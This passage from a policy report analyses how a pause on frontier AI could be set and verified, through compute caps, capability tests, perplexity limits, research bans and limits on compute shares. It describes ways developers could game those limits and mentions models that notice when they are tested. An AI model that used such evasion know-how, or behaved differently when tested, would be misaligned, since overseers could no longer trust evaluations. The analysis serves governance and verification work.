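That is a serious accusation to base on an operation count, particularly when the treaty permits other governments to disrupt dangerous AI projects. An honest developer might exceed the limit slightly because a fault forced it to repeat part of a run. The treaty requires a government that discovers such a run to report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. This lets governments deal with accidents, but it would be safer to explicitly exempt from the presumption any small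 overrun that a government reports promptly.

The presumption also doesn't cover dangerous models trained below the limits. For those, the treaty relies on its general prohibition and on testing. The technical body can halt a monitored run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The treaty doesn't define "worrisome", so this part of the supposedly numerical rule is also a capability limit, and the technical body decides when a run exceeds it.

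### Safety margins and composite indices

The usual way to handle uncertain tests is to set the legal limit well below the dangerous level. The margin has to cover errors in the test, abilities that testers failed to elicit, and any improvement before the next test.

Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold scaling buffer, meaning roughly that a model should still be below the danger level after a sixfold increase in effective compute. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict buffers confidently with its techniques. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the sixfold figure with the question of whether a model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold.

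At recent rates, developers would use up a sixfold margin in about eight and a half months. If training computation doubles every five and a half months and methods improve 2.8-fold a year, effective compute grows nearly 13-fold a year. A pause would slow this growth, especially if it also limited computation, but the drafters would still have to choose a margin without knowing how much capability a sixfold increase in effective compute brings. A wide margin might also put existing models over the limit, and the treaty would need a separate rule for those.

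Combining many tests into one index makes the measurement steadier. Lifland and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from models' results on many benchmarks. The method treats each score as depending on the model's overall capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a measures how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all the values together, so it can compare models that took different tests and add harder tests when the best models reach full marks on the old ones.

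Lifland and colleagues would include private tests to make the index harder to game, and let outside organisations test companies' internal models. A model could still score below an overall limit while being exceptionally good at designing pathogens, so a pause would need separate limits for the most dangerous skills.

They also don't use the index as the limit. Under one of their four options, the government would use it to adjust how much computing power companies must reserve for outside customers and safety work. An error would make the quotas somewhat too strict or too loose, and the government could correct them at the next measurement. Another option caps the capability of models that companies use to automate AI research. Their best guess at a workable rule for this cap is that companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. An auditor can check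 when a model finished training much more easily than how capable it is.

### What a verifier would need

To check the models a developer declares, verifiers need access to them, including unreleased models and checkpoints from training runs in progress. Verifiers must be able to fine-tune copies, remove refusals and attach tools. They also need fingerprints of the model files to confirm that the developer later uses or continues training the same model they tested.

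The computing power for the tests is fairly cheap. Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters for each token, and testers give it 1,000 tasks with ten attempts each and a million tokens per attempt. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the tests take 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 14,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization. That costs about $28,000 at $2 an hour. The actual cost may be several times higher, since inference often uses chips less efficiently than training.

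Capability tests need skilled people, who are hard to find. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires biologists who know what real weapons work involves, and governments may not want to share that knowledge with inspectors from a rival country. The inspectors would also be handling the company's most valuable files. Heim and Koessler suggest using training computation as an initial filter, then using capability tests to decide what should happen to the models it picks out. Fewer models would then need expert attention, but the filter would miss a dangerous model trained with little computation.

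Testing declared models doesn't reveal hidden ones, so inspectors still have to search for undeclared chips. A capability limit makes that search harder to plan. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors know a secret 100-day run in a 16-bit format would need about 290 H100s. Under a capability limit, the number depends on how much computation is needed to reach the forbidden capability with the best available methods, including any that only the violator knows.

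## Limits on how well a model predicts text

A loss limit forbids developers from training any model that predicts text better than a set level. Like a capability limit, it applies to the model and not to the computation used to train it. Unlike a capability limit, it requires only one short measurement, and nobody has to agree on a list of dangerous skills first.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, turned the idea into a proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He argued that AI companies should compare their models by prediction error and use the comparison in shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures, although he knew they would help competitors see where the company stood.

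### The measure and the proposed limits

Pachocki's measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. For a text of T tokens it is:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ)

Here p(xₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, after reading all the tokens before it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. L is the average loss per token over the whole text, in units called nats, and lower is better.

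Turning L back into a probability, e^(−L), shows roughly how much confidence the model typically has in the right token:

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

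OpenAI measured these losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The last row is an extrapolation, and Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities would be. He also expects that models in that range will be harder to audit and more likely to notice when someone is testing them.

He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, and would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Aubard (2026) points out in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* that the post announces no signed agreement or adopted threshold.

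A loss limit is attractive for a pause because loss already reflects the improvements in pretraining methods that weaken a FLOP cap. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, the developer reaches the loss limit with half the computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Pachocki adds that the measure works regardless of how much of the research AI is doing.

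Developers can also forecast loss by extrapolating from much smaller runs, so a verifier could object before a large run starts. But the forecast would come from the developer's own experiments, and the actual loss could be lower if a training method works better than expected.

### When the limit would start to matter

METR's analysis of OpenAI's data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, covers 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, which is seven times as fast. The time needed to get from 0.76 to 0.70 depends almost entirely on which rate continues:

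0.06 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 2.7 years

0.06 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years, or under five months

The faster rate covers only about nine months and may have a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the research accumulated over that time all at once in the spring of 2026. That would fit Mowshowitz's observation that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If so, the steep fall is partly a one-off, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

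The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Newer models train on more code, and OpenAI's test text is code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured openly released models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. The three sets of losses were closely correlated, which is some evidence against an artefact.

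According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), loss has broken from its earlier trend but the Epoch Capabilities Index has not. METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Whatever the cause, drafters can't assume that a 0.06 drop in loss always brings the same gain in capability.

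Some text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor, and Pachocki says nobody knows where it is for OpenAI's data. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes a sixth of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.40, but more than a third if it is 0.60. If avoidable error is inversely proportional to the 0.15 power of effective compute, the exponent used earlier in this report for total error, that reduction requires about 3.4 times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.40 and 23 times as much with a floor of 0.60.

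Du and colleagues (2024) found that some abilities appear only in models whose loss is below a certain level, which supports using loss to set a limit. But they also conclude that researchers can't predict all of these abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss, which makes the right limit hard to find. A limit of 0.70 is therefore a guess about the loss at which dangerous abilities appear, much like a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a guess about compute.

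### Correcting for different tokens

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, objected on the day of Pachocki's post that the raw figures are misleading because companies divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are individually easier to predict, so Anthropic's models have a lower loss per token and would seem closer to any fixed limit than they are.

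The correction is to add up the loss over the whole text and divide by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for everyone:

Loss per byte = L × T ÷ B

B is the number of bytes. Suppose two developers test their models on the same million bytes:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 350,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 nats | 0.60 nats |
| Total loss | 200,000 nats | 210,000 nats |
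| Loss per byte | 0.20 nats | 0.21 nats |
| Size of the text after compression | About 36,000 bytes | About 38,000 bytes |

The last row relies on a standard result in information theory. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, and better predictions produce a smaller file. Developer A's model compresses the text better even though its loss per token is a third higher. A limit of 0.70 per token would wrongly forbid B's model and allow A's, while a limit of 0.205 per byte would forbid only A's.

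Manheim reports that people at OpenAI quickly replied that they hadn't proposed a specific rule and that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right that the adjustment is easy to calculate. Manheim still objects that, in negotiations, a company that the uncorrected rule would hurt has to explain why the rule needs changing.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, the figure for a model with the same compression would rise from 0.86 to about 0.905 per token. The tokenizer change could then account for some of the flat stretch after GPT-4.

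Differences in tokens are easier to correct for than differences in test text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki. Each company had measured loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not how low they are. Mowshowitz thinks trends within each company are enough to begin with, but a common limit would require every company to measure loss on the same text.

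### Training after pretraining

Loss describes the base model, the one that exists at the end of pretraining. Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can then add a lot of capability without lowering the loss. A summary of his article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the losses of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
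|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki acknowledges that a model's written reasoning doesn't reduce its log-perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

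Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a loss limit. For 19 openly released reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, he fitted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to release date and the base model's loss, corrected for tokens. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress didn't depend on lower loss (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

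If the result carries over to the leading companies, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly once a limit is in force. Developers who can no longer gain from pretraining would put more people and chips into reinforcement learning, and the 6.9 could rise. Kaplan worries about the same shift because reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Lorica (2026) also reports this concern in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

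In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

These objections show that a loss limit is incomplete, but it could still be useful. Halving the rate of progress would still be a large slowdown, and Pachocki did say "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. But a pause that adds all of those also faces the difficulties of testing capabilities, which a simple measure like loss was supposed to avoid.

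### Making a model look worse

Developers normally want low loss, but under a limit they would want a capable model with high loss. The formula makes that possible because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss as soon as a Z appeared in the test. Milder versions have smaller effects that are harder to spot. If a model gave one token in every thousand a probability of one in a billion, those tokens would add about 0.02 to its loss, nearly a year's progress at the pre-2026 rate.

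Even without any cheating, a lower loss doesn't always mean a more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 60% confidence and is right seven times in ten. Its loss is 0.63. A second model answers with 99% confidence and is right eight times in ten, but its loss is higher, at 0.93.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks it would surely be easy to raise a model's loss while hardly affecting the skills that matter. Manheim replies that a base model's loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though he agrees that deliberately worsening it on a known dataset would be trivial. Both can be right, since a company that would never tamper with its model might still choose the legitimate design with the highest loss.

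Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch crude attempts to game the limit by reading the training code and data. Deciding what counts as gaming is harder. A company might have sound engineering reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once or fill in missing words instead. The model would then be worse at the task the rule measures, and an auditor would have to decide whether the company intended that.

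### Methods that developers find but don't use

A loss limit stops developers from training better base models, but they could still work out how to train them. They would build up unused methods, which they could apply all at once when the limit ended or which other developers could steal. Stein-Perlman considers this a basic flaw in any limit on models and prefers to cap the computing used for AI research. He also doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which is a problem for Pachocki's milestone. Manheim would start with a complete halt to training until companies have agreed on rules.

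Larsen and colleagues share the concern about unused methods and prefer other ways of pacing, including shifting computing away from AI research, but they still support the proposal. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and developers may never use the whole overhang if the limit lasts or is lifted gradually. Larsen and colleagues would be much more in favour if the rule also restricted research into better pretraining methods. The version they analysed is stricter than a limit at 0.70, since developers would train no models with lower loss for at least the next few months.

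Their support also depends on having a reasonable third party to apply the rule, and Pachocki's post doesn't name one.

### What a verifier would need

Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared secret text for testing models. The text should contain many kinds of writing, because a developer could raise its loss on a code-only test by training on less code. It also has to be newer than the models' training data, as Ivanov's texts were. A model that has already seen the text will predict it too well, so an honest developer could appear to break the limit. Keeping the text secret protects against a developer hiding a violation by making its model bad at predicting that particular text.

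The test text must also be long enough. If losses on individual tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, 10,000 tokens give a standard error of 0.015, and Pachocki's window from 0.68 to 0.70 is only 0.02 wide. With 250,000 tokens, the standard error falls to 0.003. Tokens in the same document aren't independent, so the true error would be larger. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

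When the authority replaces the text, it has to adjust the limit. It could do this by running the same reference models on the old and new texts and measuring how much their losses differ.

The verifier needs to test the base model, which is the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, rather than the finished product, because post-training often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The verifier also needs evidence that the product was built from that checkpoint, and a rule for where pretraining ends, since developers can mix later kinds of training into pretraining. The test should run on machines that neither side controls alone, so that the developer doesn't see the test text and the verifier can't copy the model.

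Measuring how well a model predicts text takes very little computation. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, running a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token over 250,000 tokens takes 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilization would do that much computation in about 20 minutes, although the model would have to be spread over many chips to fit in memory. By comparison, the previous section estimated that the capability tests would take 14,000 H100-hours.

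**The training data and objective.** Inspectors would read the code to see what the developer trained the model to predict, and examine the data for anything that makes the model's loss artificially high. They could also train a copy of the model further on ordinary text. If its loss drops sharply, the developer may have hidden some of the model's ability. But most models improve a little at any kind of text they train on, so the inspectors would need to train a model they trust in the same way and compare the two. Larsen and colleagues warn that some data might raise the loss in ways that are hard to undo.

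All of this applies to models that the developer declares. For undeclared models, as under a capability limit, the verifier has no fixed cluster size to look for. Suppose a secret run needs 10,000 H100s to reach 0.70 today, and methods improve 2.8-fold a year. The same run would need about 3,600 H100s after one year and about 460 after three. The limit could stay the same, but inspectors would have to find much smaller sites to enforce it.

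## Whether smaller experiments and research stay allowed

A cap on large training runs leaves smaller ones legal, and researchers usually test new training methods in small runs first. Better methods let developers train more capable models without exceeding the cap, so a pause meant to last also needs a rule for work below it. That rule could range from allowing all such work to banning some research at any scale, including work with pen and paper.

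### How much computation a new method needs

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in the openly released models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he added up the computation used for experiments in the paper that introduced it. The transformer's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilization could perform in 28 hours. A quarter of the methods took almost no computation. Many of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so nobody had to train a whole model to test them.

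Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a cap on computation or hardware. About half would have needed no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half would have needed no more than eight H100s. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts the GPT-2 limit at around 10²¹ FLOP. That is a tenth of what the draft treaty would allow in a single run without approval, although Barnett's figure covers all the experiments in a paper.

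The catalogue leaves out failed experiments and most later work to confirm that methods still help at large scale. Computation per method has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median method in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding methods that need almost no computation. But researchers under a cap would probably try to use less. Epoch AI notes that companies short of computing power already have a reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. A cap could therefore encourage the methods that weaken it fastest.

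Small experiments can together use a lot of computation. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation in total as the final run, with a median of 2.2. Denain and Wu's spending figures imply a ratio of about ten for OpenAI in 2024, although they cover all of the company's research, not just the work on one model. A developer that had to stop its largest runs could also use the freed chips for more experiments.

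### What the rule could be

| Rule for work below the cap | What developers may do | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | Any experiment, any number of times | That no run exceeds the cap |
| Monitor a band below the cap | Mid-sized runs, after approval | The size, code and data of each run in the band |
| Approve methods | Runs that use listed techniques | Whether the code contains anything new |
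| Ban some research | Only research outside the banned subjects | What researchers are working on |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines the last three. It allows developers any number of training runs below 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold. In a 16-bit format at 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s could complete about 340 runs of that size a day. The cluster's owner would still have to accept monitoring of the chips.

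For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers disclose their code and data, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse a run or demand changes. The treaty's technical body can also reject a run if it doesn't get enough access to the data. Its staff inspect the data under supervision, and a log records their access, because the data may include medical records or trade secrets. Engineers often adjust a run midway, so the body approves a set of small changes beforehand.

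At 2025 prices, a run at the Monitored Threshold costs roughly $10,000. A university group could afford that but might have trouble arranging visits by inspectors from two foreign powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models of this size have so far appeared harmless. They want to monitor runs in this range partly to learn whether methods are improving despite the treaty.

For these runs, only techniques that change a model's parameters have to be on the approved list, so a developer doesn't need approval for a better prompting method. The treaty gives no criteria for adding a technique to the list. Developers couldn't use a new training method that made models easier to monitor until the technical body listed it, and either the United States or China could veto the listing.

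Exceptions are available for safety evaluations, medicine, self-driving vehicles and other activities that the body's director-general considers safe. An exception can permit a run above the cap, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve runs in the band. The text doesn't specify whether an exception also permits unlisted techniques. If exceptions don't cover these, a hospital could get permission for a very large model but not for a new model design.

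### Banning research itself

Article VIII of the draft treaty applies whatever the size of the experiment. A test of a new training method with 10²⁰ FLOP needs no approval as a training run, but can still be illegal because of its subject. The article restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
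- methods for training at scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. The technical body divides the restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor and open to review, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may do. Governments must also stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

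These categories have no numerical thresholds, unlike the FLOP limits. A method that reduced training computation by 5% might not count as a dramatic improvement, but twenty such methods together would reduce it by nearly two-thirds. The boundary is also unclear for methods that improve a model's answers without further training. The commentary says the ban must cover advances in inference, but the article's list mentions only training methods and chips.

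Scher and colleagues go this far partly because better methods would weaken their FLOP cap, and partly because a completely different approach to AI might need far less computing. Barnett also writes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

There are precedents for restricting research, but they leave legal questions open. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether blocking publication violated free speech.

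### The case for leaving research alone

The best reason to permit experiments is that people need them to make AI safer. A researcher who wants to know whether a training technique makes models more honest usually has to train some models with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A year-long pause reduces the chance to 15% if the developer moves its research computing to safety and then resumes at the original pace. If nobody learns anything during the pause, the risk rises slightly because people keep using the existing models. The percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to any pause meant to give researchers more time.

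Safety research may also help an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that can each cheat. In its example, voluntary cooperation can last almost 19 months, or 25.5 months if both countries do matching amounts of verified safety research. Banning all experiments would remove that benefit.

A ban also affects far more people than a cap on frontier runs, since relatively few organisations can afford a run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". One online commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, would rather heavily restrict the supply of computing and let research continue more slowly. He thinks this alone might create a delay of 15 to 30 years in many cases. His estimate is a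 guess that depends on how much computing researchers need.

### Overhang and the jump when a pause ends

Overhang is unused progress or computing that builds up during a pause and allows a fast catch-up afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training computation. Counting better methods as extra computation gives:

Overhang = T × (log₁₀ k + log₁₀ g)

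T is the length of the pause in years, k is the yearly growth factor for the computing available to a frontier run, and g is the yearly improvement factor from better methods. Suppose k is 4, which means computing doubles every six months, and g is 2.8. A two-year pause then builds up 1.2 orders of magnitude of unused growth in computing and 0.9 of unused gains from better methods. The first full-sized run afterwards could have about 125 times as much effective compute as the last one before the pause.

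Unused computing power consists of chips and data centres, which inspectors can count. The draft treaty would let its council limit chip production to keep countries from stockpiling. Unused methods may exist only in researchers' notes, and a developer could start using them on a hidden cluster long before the pause ends.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains why a jump in AI capabilities might be dangerous. With gradual progress, developers can find and fix problems in relatively simple models. After a pause, they might all rush to build models much more powerful than any they had studied.

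The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that AI development has several bottlenecks, so removing one wouldn't necessarily produce a sharp jump. Its author would be less surprised by a jump if a pause held back only one input. A cap on training FLOP alone comes close to that case, because factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving methods. The overhang argument is therefore stronger against such a cap than against a treaty that also restricts chips and research.

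Lifting the cap gradually would spread out the catch-up, but governments would lose that option if the agreement collapsed. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer whose computing power quadrupled during a one-year pause could return to its original pace with 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%. It could use many of the remaining chips for safety research, but competition would push it to use them to develop AI faster.

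Unused computing can also help a country cheat during the pause. In Gan's example, a country six months behind a leader that has stopped would initially need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of growth in computing, it would need only 5.7 months, so other countries would have less time to discover the violation and respond.

### Checking what researchers do

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 measures that could help governments check a ban on research. He leaves open which research the ban should cover.

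| Target | Measures | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | A small project leaves few traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, advance registration of research plans | Covers only organisations that inspectors know about |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, screening what models are asked to do | Misses chips that inspectors haven't found |
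| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research, and secret methods, out of others' hands | Companies may not be able to stop skilled state hackers |

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. For declared organisations he prefers automated checks, which could report a suspected violation without showing the code to a foreign inspector. The inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had tricked the reviewing software or hidden code from it.

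Checking the code of monitored training runs could also make secret research less useful. A group with a few hidden chips might discover a better method but need a large cluster to benefit from it. Inspectors could recognise the method when the group tried to use it on a monitored cluster, but not if the group had a large secret data centre.

These measures work best while research needs both computing and rare experts. Tracking computing alone does little to help inspectors find the first experiments, because Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. Later stages are easier to notice because testing an idea at larger scale takes more chips.

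The scarcity of experts helps more. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical to frontier development. Governments could interview many of these staff regularly and notice if several disappeared into a secret project. Barnett warns that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and that governments may keep inspectors out of classified programmes even if nothing forbidden is happening there.

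A ban would also deter people who would rather keep legal, well-paid jobs. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a 2.8-fold yearly gain would shrink to a gain of about 11% a year with effort at 10%. The real slowdown could be smaller, since the remaining researchers might concentrate on the most promising ideas.

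### When AI does the research

Once a model can do the research that now requires rare experts, anyone with its parameters and enough chips can run many copies instead of hiring those experts. Outsiders then learn much less from interviews and employment records, and a secret project has fewer people who might report it. This may happen soon. According to IFP, a US policy institute, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" claimed that their companies were close to fully automating AI research.

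Automated researchers still need computing power for experiments, and they also need it for inference. But inference can take relatively few chips, and smaller models may run on consumer hardware. Inspectors would have to cover nearly every relevant cluster and examine what each model was doing.

Scher suggests trying to prevent the problem by limiting which models developers may train. For example, a rule could cap code at 5% of the training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research. This could stop a new model from becoming a good researcher, but it wouldn't affect capable models that already exist. For those, governments could restrict chips to running approved models. That requires a way for each chip to prove which model it is running, and a reliable test that the approved models can't do forbidden research.

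### The cost in privacy and openness

Inspectors checking a FLOP cap mainly need to know what machines are doing, but those checking a ban on research also have to follow people, code and ideas. Scher's measures include monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure offices without personal phones, and lie detectors, which scientists haven't established are reliable for screening employees. Screening inference would mean examining prompts and answers, including those of ordinary customers. Monitoring an AI system raises fewer objections than monitoring a person, but the system's work may contain a person's private information.

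Automated screening could keep most of this information from human inspectors, but Scher warns that governments could still misuse the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower protection carries little of that risk, while the more intrusive measures would need strict safeguards.

A ban on publication also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether models are safe, because they need to understand how companies build them. In the *AI 2040* discussion, a commenter proposes restricting the spread of new methods among researchers, as governments did with military radar. One of the scenario's authors replies that limits on speech would probably make public judgements about AI risks worse. Another commenter objects that if American and Chinese officials shared the methods only with each other, either government could secretly use them.

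The scenario's own plan instead makes almost all AI research public. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, supports this from experience. METR had to justify its questions to companies in advance, and the companies could redact their answers. If everyone could see the training code and repeat the experiments, rival researchers could point out a violation as it happened. Model parameters and customer data would stay protected.

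Openness would make declared research much easier to check, but it would also give every new method to people running secret projects. The blog's author accepts that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. He or she expects governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system of outside audits.

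## Limits on the share of a company's computing used to improve AI

Several proposals from 2026 would limit how much of a company's computing goes towards improving AI. They aim to slow both training and research without banning research. A verifier would count all the chips the company uses and classify every job, large or small, by its purpose.

### Running existing models only

The strictest version allows no computing for improving AI. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the US government could require companies to use 100% of their computing for external inference, which means running finished models for customers. Companies would have to stop training models, running experiments, and using their own models for research, but customers could keep using every existing model. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume.

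The rule is simple to state because it needs no FLOP threshold, capability test or special treatment for old checkpoints, which also makes it a likely choice in an emergency. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects politicians without a better plan to choose a blunt rule, such as allocating all computing to external inference. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), he adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving more of his company's computing from research to inference, so the general idea has some support in the industry.

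Requiring companies to use literally 100% of their computing for customer inference would go too far. It would forbid them from running safeguard classifiers, which are programs that check for misuse, and from keeping spare chips idle in case others fail. A government would hardly want to ban either.

Reinforcement learning creates a harder problem, because the model's attempts at tasks are themselves inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, separates inference for outside users from inference inside a company's training programme, and argues that the effects on governance depend on which of them grows. If a model writes 10,000 computer programs for customers, the computing is external inference, but if the company trains on the programs that pass their tests, the same computing is part of a training run. The company could also store the programs during the pause and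 train on them afterwards. A rule that permits "inference" rather than "external inference" would therefore let a company legally do much of its reinforcement learning, and even the stricter wording requires somebody to track how the outputs are used.

### The debate over checking inference alone

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2026, Lui distinguishes two ways outsiders could check such a pause. With inference-only verification, inspectors confirm that the monitored chips run only permitted models. They might repeat a random sample of the work and compare the outputs, or ask for zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing its contents. With training verification, inspectors check that training stays within agreed limits, such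 as a FLOP cap. This is arguably harder, but it lets some training continue.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends developing inference-only verification first. Lui considers the method useful but warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to it. Governments that can check only inference can verify a complete halt to training, but none of the partial limits that companies might accept more readily.

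The other essay, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), is by a self-described non-expert. He writes that the technical verification tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would let the data centres turn back on. On this view, governments could already enforce a crude pause, and better verification would mainly make it less disruptive.

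Making inference clusters unsuitable for training would avoid the need to judge each job. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes several measures, including wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that new checkpoints don't survive, and recomputing outputs so that almost no hidden data can leave with them. The author thinks any one of the measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to work around them. Governments might need about a year to put them in place. The hardware seems far from ready. When the engineering company Amodo Design first tried to provably wipe a rack of chips, the process took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of memory untouched.

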